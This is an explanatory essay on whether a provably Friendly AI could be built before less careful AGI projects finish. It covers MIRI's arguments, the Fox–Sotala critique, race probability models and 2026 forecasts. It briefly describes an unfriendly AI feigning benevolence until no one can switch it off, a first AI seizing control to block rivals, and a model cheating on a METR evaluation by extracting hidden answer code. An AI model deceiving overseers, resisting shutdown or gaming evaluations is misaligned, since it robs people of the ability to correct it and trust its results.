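# Can friendly AI be built in time? The argument that a provably safe design would come too late

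## What is a provably friendly AI, and why would it have to come first?

A Friendly AI (FAI) is a smarter-than-human artificial intelligence designed to have goals that are good for people and remain so as it improves itself. It would be one kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, introduced the term around 2001 at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit he had co-founded the year before. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was the main organisation to attempt a Friendly AI. An unFriendly AI (UFAI) is any smarter-than-human AI whose goals nobody made safe, whatever its builders intended.

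The design of a provably friendly AI would be mathematically proven to have chosen properties, such as preserving the AI's goals when it rewrites its own code. One of the most persistent doubts about the project is that it would finish too late, because a team that insists on proofs has more to do than a less careful team, which may well finish first. How much that matters depends on what the proofs were for and on what happens once the first powerful AI is running.

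In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined friendliness by outward behaviour, as actions that benefit people and do not harm them, rather than as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. The definition applies to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far beyond human ability. A safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false is therefore inadequate, because it will fail once the AI becomes smarter or learns the truth. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could control such an AI by force.

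An unFriendly AI could exterminate humanity without being hostile. In Yudkowsky's 2001 example, a system asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues gave the general reason in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010): people need energy and other scarce resources to live, and an AI may have other uses for those resources.

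People could also build an unfriendly AI without wanting to. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined researchers who keep adding working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system operates. They expect it to be friendly but cannot say in detail what friendliness is or what in the program would produce it. He compared the wishful thinking of some early AI researchers to that of alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but could not explain why their recipe should produce it. He did not think ignorance was deadly by itself, as long as the researchers knew they were ignorant.

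### Two tasks

By 2010 the institute had gone from defining Friendly AI by its behaviour to defining it by its motives. Yudkowsky and Shulman's paper describes it as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". Giving an AI benevolent motivations and keeping them stable as it improves itself are separate tasks.

Value specification means stating what people value, or directing an AI to it; early texts also call this goal transfer or value transfer. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot identify them by introspection. They suggested that an AI might have to learn them by watching people, asking questions or even scanning brains. A fixed list would be a bad idea even if someone could write it, since an AI loaded with the explicit morals of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But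 most random changes to a set of values make it worse, so the AI also needs some way to tell moral progress from drift. Yudkowsky and colleagues tentatively proposed an AI that does what people would have told it to do if they had known more and thought longer.

Stable self-improvement is the ability of an AI to rewrite itself many times without its goals changing. The 2010 paper starts from the idea that an AI with good goals has a reason to keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. This reason only helps if the AI can correctly predict what a change to its own code will do, and most of the technical difficulty is in making that prediction. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport are still working on the problem in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that a property "tiles" when agents maintain it over time, and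 note that earlier work on agents that must prove things about their own actions ran into Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

A friendly AI needs both a good goal and a design that keeps that goal stable when the AI rewrites itself. A stable design would preserve a bad goal just as well, and without stability a good goal would last only until the first bad rewrite.

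### What "provably" meant

The proof envisioned in the 2010 paper would cover what an AI tries to do, given what it knows, including how it rewrites itself. It would not cover how the AI's actions turn out in the world, which nobody can prove. The paper drew a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Inspecting Deep Blue's program could not have established that it would win, but might well have shown that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. A proof about what an AI tries to do is at least conceivable because a computer chip behaves almost perfectly predictably, whereas a proof about the outside world would need a complete theory of that world.

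Even this modest version is weaker than the word "provable" suggests. In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, illustrated this with examples from cryptography. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that anyone who could decrypt messages in his new system without the key could also factor a certain large number. Mathematicians assume that factoring is hard, but they have not proved it. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, a case Rabin's theorem did not cover. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. A digital signature scheme published in 2007 came with a four-page security proof, and two years later other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break.

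All of this applies to friendliness too, and Muehlhauser thought friendliness was worse off than security, because specifying it requires a good deal of philosophy, at which people have a poor record. He conceded the limits of proof most bluntly in a discussion thread, replying to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, a critique of the institute's plan by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala. "100% proofs of Friendliness aren't possible," he wrote, and he expected that a real project would need several layers of safety, social as well as technical. The institute did not expect to verify a whole AGI. One possibility Muehlhauser mentioned was to build only the top layer of control in a form that mathematicians could prove things about.

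So critics who attack the project for seeking perfect safety are attacking a goal that its advocates had given up by 2013 at the latest. But if a proof can fail through a bad specification, a false assumption or a plain mistake, it is not obvious why anyone should accept years of delay to get one.

### A billion small risks

Yudkowsky's answer, in the same thread, turns on repetition. An AI that improves itself may change its own code a very large number of times, and he took a billion as his figure. Suppose that each change carries some small chance of corrupting the AI's goals, and that each chance is independent of the others. Call the chance of corruption per change p and the number of changes n. The goals survive one change with probability 1 − p, and they survive all of them with probability

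(1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn).

Suppose p is one in a million, which would be excellent reliability in most kinds of engineering. If n is one billion, then pn is 1,000, and the chance that the original goals survive is about e^(−1000), a decimal with more than 400 zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. For a 90% chance of survival over a billion changes, p would have to be about one in ten billion. Testing could not establish a figure that low, because it would take tens of billions of trials without a failure even to begin to believe it.

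Proof seemed to avoid this problem because errors in a proof do not accumulate in the same way. Muehlhauser's post reproduces a 2005 mailing-list message in which Yudkowsky explained the point. He conceded that a proof is not certain, because the axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. In his words, "There are no independent sources of failure." His model was computer chip design, where engineers choose the intermediate steps and a machine checks the whole chain. An AI that accepted only those changes it could prove safe would then run one large risk, that something is wrong with the method of proof or the definition of "safe", instead of a billion small ones. Yudkowsky admitted that such an AI would have to be about as good at mathematics as a human mathematician.

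The arithmetic is correct, but participants in the thread under Fox and Sotala's essay questioned whether its assumptions hold for a real AI. One argued that the risks could not be independent, because the AI's method of choosing changes is either flawed or sound, and a flaw would show up again and again. If there is a 30% chance that the method is flawed, and a flawed method always ruins the goals eventually while a sound one never does, the goals have a 70% chance of surviving, whether the AI makes a thousand changes or a billion. The same commenter noted that p need not stay constant. If an AI grew more careful as it grew more able, so that a 1% risk at the first change halved at every later change, the risks would add up to only 2%, and the goals would have about a 98% chance of surviving an unlimited number of changes.

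Another participant asked why an error should be permanent, when a bug in the first version could be fixed in the fourth or the tenth. This is the weaker objection, though I think most engineers would at first consider it the stronger one.

Gandhi's reasoning applies to bad goals too. Once a rewrite changes the AI's goals, the altered AI has a reason to protect its new goals and none to restore the old ones. A bug in the code that evaluates proposed changes could also lead the AI to approve more bugs.

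Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, questioned whether an AI would change itself a billion times. An AI that does not know how to change itself safely might recognize this, as people do, and decline to make so many changes. It could instead design a new successor and hand over its values, and the successor could do the same, perhaps only a few times in total. With five handovers and a 2% risk at each, the values would still have about a 90% chance of surviving. A 2% risk may be hard to achieve, because each handover would be a much bigger change than a small code edit, but people can imagine reaching it through careful work, unlike a risk of one in ten billion. In Dai's scenario, the main difficulty also moves from stable self-improvement to value specification, because everything depends on a method of transferring values that is good enough to use on a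 new kind of mind.

The calculation therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its advocates drew. It shows that an AI which makes very many changes, and checks each by a separate fallible judgement, will almost certainly lose its goals, but not that proof is the only way to avoid this. A checking method based on testing and experience can also be right about every change or wrong about every change, and an AI can make few changes. Muehlhauser's post summarizes the institute's message as saying that an AI without a proof of correctness "definitely won't work". To justify "definitely", one would also have to show that every other method leaves the AI making many changes, each with a separate risk.

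### Why the first one matters

The urgency comes from a claim about speed. Without that claim, people could wait for a design that needed fifty years of mathematics, and careless projects would fail in the meantime and everyone would learn something from them.

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in so short a time that people cannot correct mistakes. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines clever enough to improve themselves would go on to find further improvements. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave several reasons to expect the rise to be fast. If software is the bottleneck, then by the time somebody writes the right program, there may be more than enough hardware to run many copies at high speed. Humans are also probably not near any natural limit of intelligence; the 2010 paper calls them "possibly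 [the] dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization". Yudkowsky had argued in 2006 that the range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human, so an improving AI might pass through the human range quickly.

The 2010 paper also notes that diminishing returns could slow self-improvement, because the AI may find the easy improvements first. Suppose each gain in ability leads to a further gain nine-tenths as large. The total then approaches ten times the first gain, and progress stalls. If each gain is instead one-tenth larger than the last, the twentieth is about six times the first, and the gains keep growing. Nobody has measured this ratio for a self-improving AI or knows whether it would be constant. Even Yudkowsky, the leading advocate of a hard takeoff, treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as a set of open questions in *Intelligence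 Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

In a hard takeoff, the first AI would for a while have no equal, and it might be able to stop anyone else from finishing a rival, either by taking the resources they need or by taking control outright. If that AI is Friendly, later unsafe projects would no longer be a threat. If it is unFriendly, its builders would get no second attempt, so they could not learn from failure as bridge-builders have. The AI would keep its goals for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. It might even imitate benevolence until it was too strong for anyone to switch off, so its builders would discover their mistake too late to fix it.

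The project's deadline is therefore the moment when an AI that nobody has shown to be safe becomes powerful enough that a later Friendly AI could no longer help. This may come after the first AGI arrives. In a hard takeoff, the two might be only days or weeks apart and could be treated as one date. In a slow takeoff, years could pass between them, during which people could study and correct the early systems, and perhaps use them as assistants in safety research. Fox and Sotala emphasized this possibility. Someone in the thread replied that a slow takeoff only postpones the problem, because unFriendly AIs that gain influence gradually can still end up in control, and because researchers cannot ask an AI to solve a problem they are unable to state. That seems right, but the delay would still give a late project more time to finish.

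The argument also assumes that one system gets far ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this in a public debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008. He expected improvements to spread among many competing teams, as they do in the rest of the economy. If he is right, being first matters much less. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on how the danger changes with the number of powerful AIs, argues that with a single dominant AI, the chance of a safe outcome is roughly the chance that this AI has the right goals. With many, humanity might survive even if most of them have the wrong goals, either because enough of the others are on its side or because people still have some influence in a coalition, as small states do in international politics. The essay adds that a world of many AIs has its own dangers, even when a good number of them are aligned with human interests. Still, the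 deadline in such a world depends on how much of the total power unsafe AIs already hold, and a Friendly AI that came third or tenth might be in time.

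## How does the argument run, and what chance did its authors give?

In early 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala described the Singularity Institute's plan as having two steps. The institute would first develop a perfect theory of friendliness, then use it to build a safe, working AGI before anyone else built an AGI of any kind. Fox and Sotala expected the plan to fail at the second step. Written out as premises, their reasoning is roughly this:

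1. To build a provably friendly AI, people must finish a theory that does not yet exist and then turn it into a working AGI.
2. Other teams are building AGI without waiting for the theory.
3. At least one of those teams will probably finish first, because it can use any method that works.
4. A Friendly AI that arrives after the deadline does not help.
5. Therefore, a provably friendly AI will probably arrive too late to help.

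The conclusion follows only if the deadline comes soon after the first AGI, rather than years later as in a slow takeoff. The premises also don't specify how the rival AI would behave. If it happened to treat people well, the Friendly AI's late arrival would matter much less.

Someone who accepts the conclusion can reasonably keep working on Friendly AI, because a project that will probably be late may still be the best use of a researcher's time if the alternatives are worse. Fox and Sotala asked that "some effort" go into the case where a less careful team wins, not that the institute stop working on Friendly AI. They allowed that the institute, as almost the only group working on friendliness theory, might do best to concentrate on that theory.

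### Who would finish first?

The institute wanted an AI with a clear hierarchy of goals, but the few AGI designs that people could examine in 2013 looked nothing like that. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by the researcher Ben Goertzel, was a large, messy system with several human-like drives, and its builders hoped to exploit interactions between its parts. Fox and Sotala thought a team willing to use various imperfect techniques would have a decisive lead over a team working from pure theory.

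People at the institute had told Fox to expect the opposite. They argued that nobody can add safety to a finished AI, so friendliness research has to settle basic design questions that every AGI builder faces. A team with the right answers would save itself a lot of work. Its rivals, starting from mistaken principles, would succeed only when hardware became powerful enough for something close to brute force.

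But if the answers were that useful, a rival could take them and leave out the safety. Somebody would also still have to turn the theory into a working system. Fox and Sotala compared the problem to that of AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly intelligent agent. Researchers had scaled AIXI down to run some toy systems, but a practical version would have to depart a long way from the mathematics. The same would be true of an AGI based on the institute's theory, so even that AGI would need safety measures that nobody had proved. Someone in the discussion below the essay objected that engineers can prove real programs correct, although doing so is very hard and very expensive for large ones. This is a fair answer to the worry about errors, but the work of proving a large program correct would add to the delay.

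When asked why anyone should expect the institute's AGI design to be ahead of the others, Muehlhauser replied, "We shouldn't. It probably won't." He added that the institute could still try, and that it could also try to influence the people who would be leading AGI research 10 to 40 years later. He noted that Yudkowsky might disagree. Muehlhauser had good reason to defend the institute's prospects, so his concession is stronger evidence than its critics' predictions.

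It was still only a judgement, and another participant wrote that the claim of a decisive lead badly needed a citation, since neither approach had come anywhere near a self-improving AI. That complaint was reasonable in 2013, and people who expected the careful project to lose had to argue from other technologies. One commenter on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, pointed out that the world's economy depended on encryption schemes that nobody had proved secure. Another said that nobody had proved the first aeroplane safe. These examples suggest that unproven technology tends to arrive first, but they come from fields where people can survive a failure and learn from it.

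The winning team might not know it was in a race. Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a blogger's version of the argument, describes someone toying with advanced machine-learning code, or trying to make a practical form of AIXI, when the system unexpectedly turns out to be superintelligent. The argument does not depend on such an accident, but if one happened, the builders would probably not have prepared even imperfect safety measures.

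### Two doubters who were building AGI

Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who both helped build rival AI efforts, had criticized the project some years before Fox and Sotala. In 2009 Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote a blog post on how to fund safe AGI. A later LessWrong post, *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, quotes the relevant passage. Legg's impression was that the institute trusted only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought that betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", meant almost certain failure. He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.

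Legg had two objections. The first is that a single team among many is unlikely to win, even if it is as fast as the others. Against ten equally good rivals, it has one chance in eleven, or about 9%. The second is that having to prove its design safe lowers the team's chance further, though Legg did not say by how much.

A LessWrong commenter also recalled Legg saying, more or less, that it was not practical to formalize friendliness before anyone had built some form of AGI. This second-hand claim would be a more serious objection than slowness, because researchers who needed to study an early AGI before they could write the theory could not finish the theory first, however fast they worked.

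Goertzel set out his objections in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He knew the Singularity Institute well, since it had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and he had for a time held the title of Director of Research there. "Scary Idea" was his name for the view that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. After he wrote about his own AGI project, people influenced by the Singularity Institute told him they hoped the project would fail so that it would not kill everybody, but he continued with it. He argued that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he or anyone else wrote.

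He doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible at all. He had sketched a design called GOLEM, which he considered a possible path to one and closer to the goal than anything the institute had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He strongly suspected that any system with a high level of general intelligence, running on realistic hardware, would have to be unpredictable to some degree. He based this suspicion on neuroscience and his own design work, and did not claim to have proved it. If he was right, the project would fail even without competitors, and more time would not help.

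Goertzel also rejected the assumption that makes a late proof fatal. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. Meanwhile, people could build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they thought and behaved. He expected those experiments to produce a theory of AGI ethics, and people could then decide whether to continue or pause. On this view, it is normal to have no proof in time for the first AGI. The view depends on the early systems being weak enough to study safely, and Goertzel admitted that he could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with any confidence.

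### Ten per cent against sixteen

Suppose that a well-meaning team accepts that a proof will probably be late. Whether it should switch to another method depends on how good the other method is. In a LessWrong discussion around 2010, one commenter put the choice into symbols. Let F be the route of formalizing friendliness first and O some other promising route. Let W mean that the team wins the race, and G that its AI leads to a good outcome. The team should then compare

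P(W | F) × P(G | W, F) with P(W | O) × P(G | W, O).

On each side, the first term is the chance of winning by that route, and the second is the chance that such a win turns out well. The commenter thought winning was many orders of magnitude less likely by the formal route, and that a win by a well-chosen other route had more than a 1% chance of turning out well. On those figures, the other route is clearly better.

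Another participant thought it foolish to be so sure about the timing of anything as complicated as friendliness mathematics and AGI. The argument requires a good deal of certainty because the alternative is so dangerous. If the alternative has a 10% chance of finishing first, and a 1% chance of turning out well if it does, its overall chance of success is one in a thousand. A team with a reliable proof would do just as well with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing first.

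Fox chose less extreme numbers for his comparison with heuristic safety, meaning safety measures supported by testing and experience without a proof. He supposed that the institute had a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, while remarking that there is really no such thing. He would rather have a 40% chance of achieving a method that was only 40% safe:

0.10 × 1.00 = 10%

0.40 × 0.40 = 16%

In the discussion below Sotala and Fox's essay, Yudkowsky replied that the 40% safety was imaginary. He had seen many people propose ideas that they thought had a 40% chance of working, and he was sure the real chance was zero. He thought that people who are content with 40% stop thinking before they find the flaw, and that only someone who insists on knowing that a method works will push far enough to discover that it doesn't. He advised picking one part of the problem and solving it well enough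 to know it was solved. He compared adding friendliness to an AI not designed for it to making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm.

If the heuristic method's real chance of being safe is s, Fox's second product becomes 0.40 × s. This matches the 10% for a provably safe design when s is 25%, so the heuristic method is better only if s is higher than that. If s is 1%, the heuristic method succeeds only 0.4% of the time, and Yudkowsky is right to prefer a small chance of a proof.

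Fox had partly anticipated this. Because people are overconfident, he wrote, an intuitive estimate of "99%" really means 70%. Taken literally, this means that a method that seems 99% certain to fail has a 30% chance of being safe, so the heuristic route has a 12% chance of success and is slightly ahead again. But the same doubt should apply to Fox's own guesses. If the true chance of finishing a provable design in time were 13% instead of 10%, the provable design would be ahead. Small changes like this keep reversing the result, and nobody in the exchange had evidence precise enough to settle it.

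Yudkowsky's argument about a billion small risks did support a figure near zero, but it is much weaker if the risks are not separate. A reply in defence of the essay added that its authors had already granted most of his point. They agreed that heuristic safety would probably be useless in a hard takeoff soon after the first AGI. They were less sure that such a takeoff was coming, and in a slow one some people might keep imperfect AGIs under control while others finished a trustworthy one. If heuristic methods are worthless in a hard takeoff and 50% safe in a slow one, and the two are equally likely, the methods are 25% safe overall, which is the break-even point.

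Fox's actual advice was to work on both in parallel. If neither kind of work took anything away from the other, and people fell back on the heuristic method whenever the provable design was unfinished, the total chance of success on his numbers would be

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 24.4%.

With heuristic methods that are only 1% safe, the total would be about 10.4%, so the fallback would add almost nothing but would do no harm. Its main drawback is that it takes people and money. The institute had very few researchers, so assigning any to the fallback left fewer to work on the theory.

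### Why a tiny chance divided people

Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor to LessWrong, had argued about the same choice in 2011. Both thought the chance of building a Friendly AI before an unfriendly one took off was very small. Dai concluded that people should put the research on hold, while Nesov thought they should continue it.

Dai used the word "tiny" when discussing decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which the institute regarded as part of the foundations of friendliness. He wrote that even a complete solution would leave so many other problems that the chance of success would still be tiny, unless people first developed more able researchers, perhaps through whole brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a person's brain, or by raising human intelligence. Open research on the foundations could also help people who were building AGI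 without safety, and Dai thought that even a small increase in that danger would outweigh what the research could achieve. He wanted the work to stop until one of the other technologies arrived or was close.

Nesov accepted that the chance was tiny and said he wanted to increase it. He argued that its size did not matter "as long as our actions improve it". Dai answered that this was true of the overall chance of a good future, but that Nesov was applying it to only one way of getting there. Research that improved the chance of building a Friendly AI directly could still lower the overall chance if it made better researchers less likely to arrive in time.

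Nesov then gave his own figures, from memory. He put the risk of never solving Friendly AI at about 95% if people worked on it before brain emulation, and about 97% if they did not. By these figures, early research raises the chance of eventual success from about 3% to 5%, an increase of two-thirds. Nesov also distinguished the danger in any given period from the danger of never succeeding. Early research might make the next few decades more dangerous and still improve the final odds.

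The disagreement comes down to the value of waiting. Let f be the chance that research now leads directly to a Friendly AI. Let d be the amount by which the research reduces the chance of reaching the later period, when abler researchers could try again. Let w be the chance of success for people who do reach it. Research now is worthwhile if

f > d × w.

If f is 1% and abler researchers would have a 50% chance of success, the research does more harm than good once it lowers the chance of reaching them by more than two percentage points. If they would have only a 5% chance, it could lower the chance of reaching them by almost twenty points and still be worthwhile. These figures are illustrative, but Nesov described the disagreement in the same way. He agreed that people should sacrifice the first attempt if the second had much better odds. He did not think it did, because the danger from unfriendly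 AI would be greater by then and abler people could also build an unfriendly AI very quickly.

He had another reason not to wait. People had sometimes created impressive theories within a few decades, so the fact that nobody could yet see how to solve the problem was only weak evidence that nobody could solve it in that time. In about fifty years it would probably be clearer whether a solution was possible, but by then it would probably be too late to start.

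A third participant, who admitted to writing under strong emotion, objected that nobody can predict long-term effects well enough to justify a fairly predictable short-term loss. On that view, Nesov's difference of two percentage points is far too small to rely on. The objection is good because the difference between 95% and 97% is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. But it also weakens Dai's case for waiting, which depends on equally distant effects.

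The order that Dai preferred later gained support at the institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that in 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. They still seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

### A race between two dates

Most of the figures so far are direct guesses at the chance of success. The race calculation instead gets the chance of finishing in time from two simpler estimates, one of when a Friendly AI will be ready and one of when the deadline will fall. Nobody knows either date, so each estimate is a probability distribution over dates.

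In the simplest version, both dates follow exponential distributions, which means that each project has the same chance of finishing in any year, however long it has already been running. Suppose that a Friendly AI would take 60 years on average and a rival AGI 20, and that the deadline falls as soon as the rival AGI exists. The Friendly AI project then finishes at a rate of 1/60 per year and the rival at a rate of 1/20, which is three times as high. Whenever the first of the two finishes, it is three times as likely to be the rival. The chance that the Friendly AI comes first is

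(1/60) / (1/60 + 1/20) = 1/4, or 25%.

Many people would expect a project that takes three times as long to have almost no chance. It has one chance in four because the dates are so uncertain, and in some cases the slow project is lucky or the fast one gets stuck. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the basic case | Chance that Friendly AI comes in time |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
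| Two rival teams, each with an average of 20 years | 14% |
| Theory first (average 40 years), then construction (average 20 years) | 17% |
| Friendly AI takes exactly 60 years | 5% |
| Even odds that nobody can build a provably friendly AI | 12.5% |
| Deadline falls 10 years after the first rival AGI | 37% |

The basic case gives a Friendly AI about a 15% chance of being ready within ten years, which is hard to believe of a project that has not finished its theory. The case with separate stages for theory and construction is the closest to the plan that Fox and Sotala described. Its average is still 60 years, but the chance of success falls to 17%, because the project can no longer finish early through a single stroke of luck. If the project takes exactly 60 years, it succeeds only if the rival takes longer, which has a 5% chance. All three cases have the same average, so an estimate of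 the average is not enough. The chance of success also depends on how likely the project is to finish unusually early, and research whose steps must follow one another rarely does.

The last row shows how much a slow takeoff of the kind Goertzel expected could help a late project. Ten extra years raise its chance from 25% to 37%.

The calculation also treats the two dates as independent, although the same discovery could bring both forward. If a breakthrough halves both averages, to 30 years and 10, the chance stays at 25%, because only the ratio between them matters. To illustrate Dai's worry about open research, suppose that a published result cuts the average for a Friendly AI from 60 years to 50 and the average for a rival from 20 to 16. The chance that the Friendly AI comes first falls slightly, to 24%, even though its average dropped by more years than the rival's.

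A design finished in time could still fail if its proof has a false assumption or the AI has the wrong goal. If there is a 25% chance of finishing in time and an 80% chance that the finished design is safe, the chance of success is 20%. The averages of 60 and 20 years are only examples. Fox and Sotala gave no date for either event, and Muehlhauser's "10-40 years" was a loose remark about who would be leading the field, with no probabilities.

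## How much time is there before other AI arrives?

In 2013, the people arguing about the project had only loose ideas of when a rival AI would arrive. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a world in which unFriendly AI was due in 2055 instead of 2035, because that would leave more time for research, but he attached no probability to either date. In a comment under Fox and Sotala's essay, Muehlhauser mentioned the people who would lead AGI research 10 to 40 years later, or between 2023 and 2053. The early end of that range has now passed, and 2035 is nine years away.

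The forecasts made in 2026 are far more detailed, but they range from "about now" to the middle of the century. Much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different events.

### What the forecasters are predicting

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are two of the people behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and skilled forecasters about a much more demanding event. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the two with a prediction of "AGI 2027" by the investor Nathan Benaich, who did not define AGI. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports a new estimate that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave in October.

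| Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Mid-2030 (median) |
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | An AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
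| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | An AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 (median, if it happens by 2100) |

A median here is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The condition on the panel's 2050 median matters because its experts gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. This implies that they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of that, or very roughly 40%.

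In a later update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so a pause would mean later dates.

Even people who use the same definition disagree. Lifland's date for the automated coder is two years after Kokotajlo's, and a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog attributes much of the gap to intuition about how quickly coding agents will improve. In October the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said AGI already existed and 24% expected it within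 two years, while just over half thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, but it shows that better definitions would not remove the disagreement.

Recent progress supports the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. This is a reason to move the panel's 2050 estimate earlier, but not to adopt a company leader's date, because 18 months of progress is a limited test of a forecast about nearly all non-physical work.

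### Which event is the deadline?

None of these events is the project's deadline, the point after which a Friendly AI would come too late to help.

The first AGI could arrive well before that. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside evaluators disagreed. Even if Brockman was right, a Friendly AI finished next year would not be too late, because people are still deciding which systems to release. OpenAI has since abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

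The event the panel forecast could instead come after the deadline. An AI would not qualify if it cost ten times as much as a human expert, or if it was brilliant at AI research and computer security but poor at a fifth of office work. Either AI might still be powerful enough to take control, so the 2050 median is not an estimate of the deadline, even for someone who trusts the panel completely.

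Hassabis's standard is demanding in another way. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on knowledge available by 1911 would have to work out general relativity. An AI could fail this test and still be very good at finding small improvements to its own training.

Automated AI research is a better guide, because a hard takeoff would probably begin there. An automated coder is only part of it, since people might still choose which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its members disagree about how soon this would follow the automated coder. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead set a minimum gap of six months between the two, in case the model had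 missed research steps that must happen in order. In three-quarters of them, he also set a maximum of two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware production.

The event closest to the deadline is the arrival of a system that people cannot stop. None of the forecasters in the table gives a date for it. That date depends on what the AI can do, how well people guard their computers, and how soon they notice trouble. The most useful estimate is therefore a date for automated research plus a gap that depends on the speed of the takeoff.

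### What the task tests measure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known evidence about the pace of AI progress. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the AI completes half the time. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. METR warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

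The horizon has recently doubled about every four months. Growing from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, so at that pace an AI would reach a one-year horizon around mid-2028.

Kokotajlo's April forecast relied on a calculation of this kind, with a stricter success rate of 80%. He had first assumed that an automated coder would need a three-year horizon, but lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

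The measurements have also become less reliable. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Results depend even more on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that AI would reach a 50% horizon of years or decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted a horizon of only hours or days.

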